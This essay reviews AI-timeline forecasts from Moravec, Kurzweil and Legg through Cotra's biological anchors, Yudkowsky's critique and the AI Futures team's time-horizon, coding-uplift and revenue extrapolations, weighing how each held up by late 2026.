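When Hans Moravec began working on robot vision in the early 1970s, his adviser John McCarthy thought existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec disagreed, because the laboratory's computer couldn't even process stereo images in real time. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) describes how his estimates changed over the next thirty years.

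| When he made the estimate | Operations a second | Machine and date |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked chips, in about ten years, with an effort like the Apollo programme |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer in about 20 years, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 computer by about 2030 |

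The estimated requirement rose a hundredfold, but the predicted date changed little from the mid-1980s onward. Moravec raised his estimate tenfold in the 1990s, but he also found that the cost of computing was falling faster than he had thought, and the two corrections roughly cancelled out.

In his 1998 paper, he predicted that cheap machines would have the required power in the 2020s. Price mattered because he thought nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when there were already "millions of inexpensive original-model humans". By his figures, computer capacity had doubled every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s.

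His 1999 article *Rise of the Robots* provides a starting point for the formula. Apple's new $1,600 iBook could carry out about 500 million instructions a second, 1/200,000 of the requirement. Covering the remaining 5.3 orders of magnitude would take until 2034 at the slowest of the three rates, 2025 at the middle one and 2017 at the fastest.

The processing speed arrived on time. Nvidia's RTX 5080, a graphics card that went on sale for $999 in 2025, does over 100 trillion operations a second at the reduced precision that neural networks use. A whole computer costs more than the card, but $1,000 in 1998 was worth nearly $2,000 in 2025. Such a computer still has far less than the 100 terabytes of memory that Moravec also called for.

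A machine of Moravec's specification can run a small language model well, but it is far too slow to train a large one. Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which would take such a machine 12,000 years. Moravec expected training a program to need more computing power than running it. He imagined factory supercomputers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own computer, that would train a program once and copy it into many robots. Companies now train and distribute models in much the same way, but even his factory machine would have needed 12 years to train Llama 3.1 405B.

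Machines can also have the required hardware before they have intelligence. Turing was right that computers would have a billion bits of memory by 2000, but they still couldn't play his imitation game. Moravec allowed for a delay between the two, and in *Rise of the Robots* he expected machines to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050.

Later writers often make Moravec sound more reckless than he was. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) says he predicted in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that strong AI would arrive around 2010. The book predicts that a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10 trillion operations a second by 2010, and that a $1,000 computer would do so by 2030. The supercomputer came early, as by 2004 Virginia Tech had connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured over 10 trillion operations a second.

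### Kurzweil's and Legg's dates

Ray Kurzweil used a higher requirement than Moravec and expected it to be affordable sooner. According to Yudkowsky, Kurzweil calculated in 2001 that matching a brain takes 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second and that a $1,000 computer would reach that speed in 2023. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he lowered the requirement to 10¹⁶. He predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029 and that the Singularity, his term for a profound transformation of human abilities, would come in 2045.

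The hardware forecast was wrong. The RTX 5080 is one to two orders of magnitude short of 2 × 10¹⁶, depending on the precision counted. The Turing test forecast has done much better, since GPT-4.5 won most of its five-minute games in 2025. But those games were full of small talk and don't settle whether a machine can pass the stricter test Kurzweil had in mind. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $10,000 that a machine would pass by 2029, under rules that give each judge two hours with each contestant.

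Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, gave a probability curve in 2009 instead of a single date. Aigazine reports that his most likely year for human-level AI was about 2025 and that his average was about 2028, which is later because the curve has a long tail of late dates. He has kept close to this estimate. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes a recent interview in which he defined minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expects full AGI, which would also cover exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years after minimal AGI.

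| Forecast | Claim | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ instructions a second in cheap machines in the 2020s | Right |
| Moravec, 1999 | Robots start to rival human intelligence by 2050 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second for $1,000 in 2023 | Wrong |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | A machine passes the Turing test by 2029 | Met early in short games, open under the rules of his bet |
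| Legg, 2009 | Human-level AI, most likely in 2025, on average in 2028 | Open, and dependent on the definition |

How accurate Legg's forecast was depends on the definition of general intelligence. Chen and colleagues think AI has already reached human level, which would put its arrival very close to his most likely year. But on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, GPT-5 was only a little over halfway to that level in 2025.

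### The forecasts people remember

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues, credits Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg with pioneering this method and says it has a "surprisingly good track record". The paper compares their forecasts with what most people would have said at the time, that human-level AI was nowhere in sight, and all three did well by that standard.

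But people remember these three partly because their dates now look good. Other forecasts have fared worse. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive in the twentieth century. Yudkowsky himself, as a teenager in 1999, gave 2020 as the most realistic date for an AI that improves itself beyond human control, and expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. Lenat repeatedly predicted a breakthrough for Cyc. A fair track record would count every forecast made by the same method, including forgotten ones.

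*How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to 1950. More than a third expected it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The predictions looked much the same whether or not they came from experts, and whether or not they had already failed.

This matters for the remembered forecasts because anyone who said "in about twenty years" between 2000 and 2010 was predicting a year between 2020 and 2030. Kurzweil's 2029 was 24 years ahead, and Legg's 2028 was 19. Habit alone would have produced these dates. It happened to give a good answer in that decade, but the same habit gave 1985 to someone writing in 1965.

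The best evidence that they weren't just forecasting out of habit is that their dates stayed about the same, whereas someone who always says "twenty years" gives a later date every year. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Kurzweil and Legg were both forecasting the late 2020s by about 2000, and a quarter of a century later Legg still gives even odds for 2028. Moravec's date for cheap hardware also stayed around 2030 from the mid-1980s to 2004. But his date for intelligence itself moved later, which suggests that the calculation fixed the hardware date much more firmly than the date for AI.

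### How the biological anchors worked

Moravec and Kurzweil estimated the computation needed to run a mind, while Cotra's report estimated the computation needed to train one. She wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, to forecast when "transformative AI" would arrive. Karnofsky, who helped run the foundation, defines the term in *Forecasting transformative AI* as AI powerful enough to bring about a new, qualitatively different future, and summarizes her method step by step.

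Cotra started with a neural network about ten times the size of a human brain, in case artificial networks use their size less efficiently. Such a network learns by trial and error, so the computation required for training depends on how many attempts it needs and how much each one takes. Both increase with the size of the network. She then estimated when falling prices, better algorithms and rising budgets would make the training affordable.

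By this estimate, training the network on the hardest human tasks in 2021 would have cost around a million trillion dollars. Even a laboratory willing to spend a trillion dollars would have had to wait for the cost to fall by a factor of a million.

The reviewers argued most about the length of each attempt. A network can get immediate feedback on a guess about the next word, but it might have to work for weeks on a scientific paper before anyone can judge it. If each attempt lasts a day instead of a second, training takes 86,400 times as much compute (4.9 orders of magnitude). That adds nearly nine years to the wait if growth is 3.6 times a year, and nearly five if it is 10.7 times. But long tasks might break down into short ones, as an essay breaks down into sentences, and then most of the extra compute would be unnecessary.

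Cotra combined six anchors. Three are based on brain-sized networks with short, medium and long tasks. The others are based on the computation a brain does while growing up, the size of the genome, and the computation all animals did during evolution. In *Biological Anchors*, Alexander (2022) reports the combined result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Karnofsky gives over 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2055.

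The evolution anchor attracted the most ridicule, because nearly all of its computation came from nematodes, which are tiny worms. Alexander's review gives its size as 10⁴⁵ operations, while Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* gives Cotra's figure as 10⁴¹.

Ahuja and Schmidt checked Cotra's estimate by calculating how much computation the total energy that the Earth has received from the Sun could have powered if all life had turned energy into computation as efficiently as a human body does. The answer, 2 × 10⁴⁰, should be an upper limit, because the average organism computes much less efficiently. It is a fifth of Cotra's figure, so her estimate seems to be too high. But a factor of five moves the date for this anchor by only about a year if computation grows 3.6 times a year.

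The report was very influential. Ahuja and Schmidt cite a 2023 survey in which it was the second most common source that people deferred to about AI timelines, after their own "inside view".

### One neglected number

In his review, Alexander attributes the late date mainly to Cotra's underestimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given task every two to three years, or improve efficiency by about 30% a year. The research group Epoch AI later measured a gain of about 200% a year, or a tripling.

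Cotra took her rate from a study of image-recognition networks from AlexNet onward, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months, a gain of about 68% a year. She then lowered the rate because researchers can improve faster on a narrow task with a clear score than on something nobody has built yet. Her argument was reasonable, but the rate needed to be raised. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task, where researchers had already found most of the savings. Later work showed that algorithms improve much faster on tasks at the frontier, so even the unadjusted 68% would have been far too slow.

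On a logarithmic scale, going from 30% to 200% explains about three-quarters of the difference between 3.6 and 10.7. Smaller mistakes explain the rest. For example, Cotra didn't account for companies making their training runs longer. The 3.6 may also be wrong, because Epoch's figure for the growth in physical computation alone is 3.6 too, and Alexander may have mixed up the two.

Cotra wrote that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed this at the time and warned that a complicated model can depend on one or two weak numbers, though he was more worried about Moore's law. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that the model used single values for important but very uncertain quantities. If Cotra had used a wide range for the growth rate, early dates would have looked more likely.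 Her published curve gave less than a 10% chance of AI arriving as early as forecasters now expect.

In 2023 Tom Davidson extended the model to include AI systems speeding up AI research. His version predicted that AI could automate the whole economy by about 2040. John Crox updated it in 2025. Alexander reports that with Epoch's growth figures, the date becomes 2030, and takes this as evidence that the rest of the method was sound.

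Crox's own account is less flattering to the original requirement, because he changed two things:

| Version of Davidson's model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Original | About 2040 |
| Faster growth only | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

The 2030 date is an average over several scenarios, which range from 2026 to the mid-2030s. The lower requirement moved the date by more than the faster growth did, so correcting the growth rate alone did not fix the forecast. Crox replaced a requirement based on brains, 10³⁶ operations, with one based on what AI could already do, 2 × 10³² operations. He got the lower figure by estimating that the AI systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the work in AI research. That percentage was a guess, and he also tried 1% and 10%.

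### Whether biology can date anything

Yudkowsky had rejected this approach in 2021. He argued that the date of AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computation it takes to build one with that knowledge. Forecasters can plot the available computing power but have no such graph for the knowledge, and measuring the brain doesn't tell them how much computation a given level of knowledge requires.

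He illustrated his objection to biological comparisons with the brain's power use, which is about 20 watts. He argued that nobody would conclude that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy so differently. He thought they use computation just as differently, and that people find comparisons of computation more convincing only because they understand them less.

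Running Llama 3.1 405B at the pace of speech takes about 3 × 10¹² operations a second. On an Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, that takes roughly 10 watts if the chip is serving many users at once and works at a fifth of its full speed. The brain's power consumption, about 20 watts, therefore turned out to be a good estimate of what a conversational machine uses. It would still have been useless for predicting when one would be built, because computers could draw 20 watts long before anyone could build such a machine.

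Yudkowsky also argued that biological estimates based on the most demanding method, such as repeating evolution, will nearly always be too high, because people keep learning to do things with fewer resources. His strongest criticism was that Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress didn't fit history. It implied that computing had become only about 50 times more efficient at producing intelligence between 2006 and 2021, so researchers using 2006 methods should have been able to match any AI system of 2021 with 50 times the computing power. He found this absurd. Cotra's rate later proved wrong, although he didn't offer a better one.

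Yudkowsky added a jibe called Platt's law, that every forecast puts strong AI thirty years away, as Cotra's median did. In his 2022 essay, Alexander replied that, by Yudkowsky's own account, Moravec and Kurzweil had both put it 22 years away. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge did say thirty years in 1993, but he knew about Platt's law. Armstrong and Sotala's range of 15 to 25 years describes most forecasts better.

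In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky answered that Cotra had asked when her expensive route to AI would become affordable, without assuming that anyone would take it. By then, somebody would probably have used it or found a cheaper one. He therefore read the report as setting a soft upper bound on the date, since cheaper methods would only make AI arrive sooner. He also didn't consider it an insult to be compared with Moravec, whose forecast he found impressive for its time.

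The upper bound of 2052 has not been contradicted so far. But Cotra wrote that her probabilities were most reasonably read as "a rough central estimate", and her median became influential as a date. An upper bound of 2052 is also not much help to someone deciding what to do in 2026.

Yudkowsky's record is mixed. He doubted that the GPT design would get far beyond GPT-3, and guessed that a larger version would behave "like GPT-4 would, but not much better". Models descended from that design have since gone much further. He named mixtures of experts as one technique that might make training cheaper, though he said he didn't expect much from it. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 both use it. He offered few dates, but according to Alexander's 2022 essay, Yudkowsky once gave the economist Bryan Caplan even odds, not entirely seriously, on the world ending by 2030.

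In his 2026 review, Alexander argued that no new paradigm had arrived and that progress had mostly followed the measured trends. He gave Yudkowsky credit for a different part of the argument, that AI would come sooner than 2050 because either deep learning would pay off quickly, which it did, or researchers would find something better.

A critic on LessWrong replied that something new arrived in 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. GPT-5 used less than about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as its predecessor. The critic has a point, because Ivanov found that about half of the recent improvement in open-weight models came without any improvement in their pretraining loss, and a graph of pretraining computation would have missed that half. Whether to call reasoning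 training a new paradigm or a large algorithmic improvement is mostly a matter of terminology, since it builds on the same networks.

The critic also attacked the averaging of anchors. When you multiply five guesses that are each off by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel, and the result is typically off by a factor of less than five. The result soon becomes unreliable as the errors in the guesses grow. The critic tried the method on the number of car dealerships in the United States and was wrong by a factor of ten. The method fails completely if one of the guesses has nothing to do with the answer, and the critic saw the nematodes as a sign that the process was producing such guesses. Alexander had already answered this objection by noting that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that using only a brain-sized network with tasks of hours to days gives almost the same date.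 This defends the average only if the brain-sized network was a good choice. According to Yudkowsky, Cotra's network had about 300 trillion parameters, over 60 times Li's estimate for GPT-5.5.

### Measuring the machines instead

The AI Futures forecasters stopped using the brain as an anchor because they thought better evidence was now available. Once AI systems can do part of the job, forecasters can measure how much they do and extend the trend. In 2025 the team used METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a given model completes about half the time. They predicted when the time horizon would be long enough for an "automated coder", an AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

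Their median for a slightly stronger milestone moved from 2027 or 2028 to 2032 in that model. Most of the shift came from changes in how they modelled AI's effect on research, and less came from new evidence about AI. Changing the equations can evidently still move a forecast by years, even when the forecast is based on measurements.

By the summer of 2026, they had found serious weaknesses in the time horizon as well. Nobody knew what length of task would be enough, or whether any finite length would be, and people disagreed about how sharply the trend should bend upwards. They now give most weight to "coding uplift", which is how much faster programmers at AI companies work with AI than without it. Its advantage is that it's clearer how much uplift would be enough.

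Their simplest version uses the same formula as Moravec, applied to the uplift minus one, because an uplift of 1 means no help at all. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the uplift of an automated coder at 20, and the doubling time at five months:

log(19 ÷ 1) ÷ log 2 = 4.2 doublings, or 21 months

That gives the spring of 2028. The uncertain number here is the current uplift. A METR study measured only 1.04 to 1.2, which is probably too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4 in April 2026, which is probably too high. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 lengthens the wait by a year, to 33 months.

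Revenue is useful here because companies count it carefully. By the team's figures, the leading AI companies were earning about $20 billion a year at the end of 2025, and that figure was growing 4.1-fold annually. The formula gives six years until they earn $100 trillion a year, most of the world's output. The team admits this is partly silly, because every fast-growing industry so far has levelled off. In 2026 the team instead related revenue to an index of AI ability and guessed how much a company would earn when it had an automated coder, but that amount is also hard to know.

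Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident when time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave him nearly the same date. Lenat and Feigenbaum were similarly reassured when three calculations each came to a million frames. Kokotajlo chose the uncertain inputs for his three methods himself. The team tried not to look at the results while choosing, but they acknowledge that their existing views may have influenced them.

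The team also checks its forecasts against events. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop. By the summer of 2026, it judged that progress was running at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on the measure, so the scenario had been too fast, the opposite error to Cotra's. In the scenario, the Chinese government also merged the country's AI projects by the middle of 2026, which apparently hadn't happened. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and Kokotajlo moved his own forecast one month earlier to account for this.
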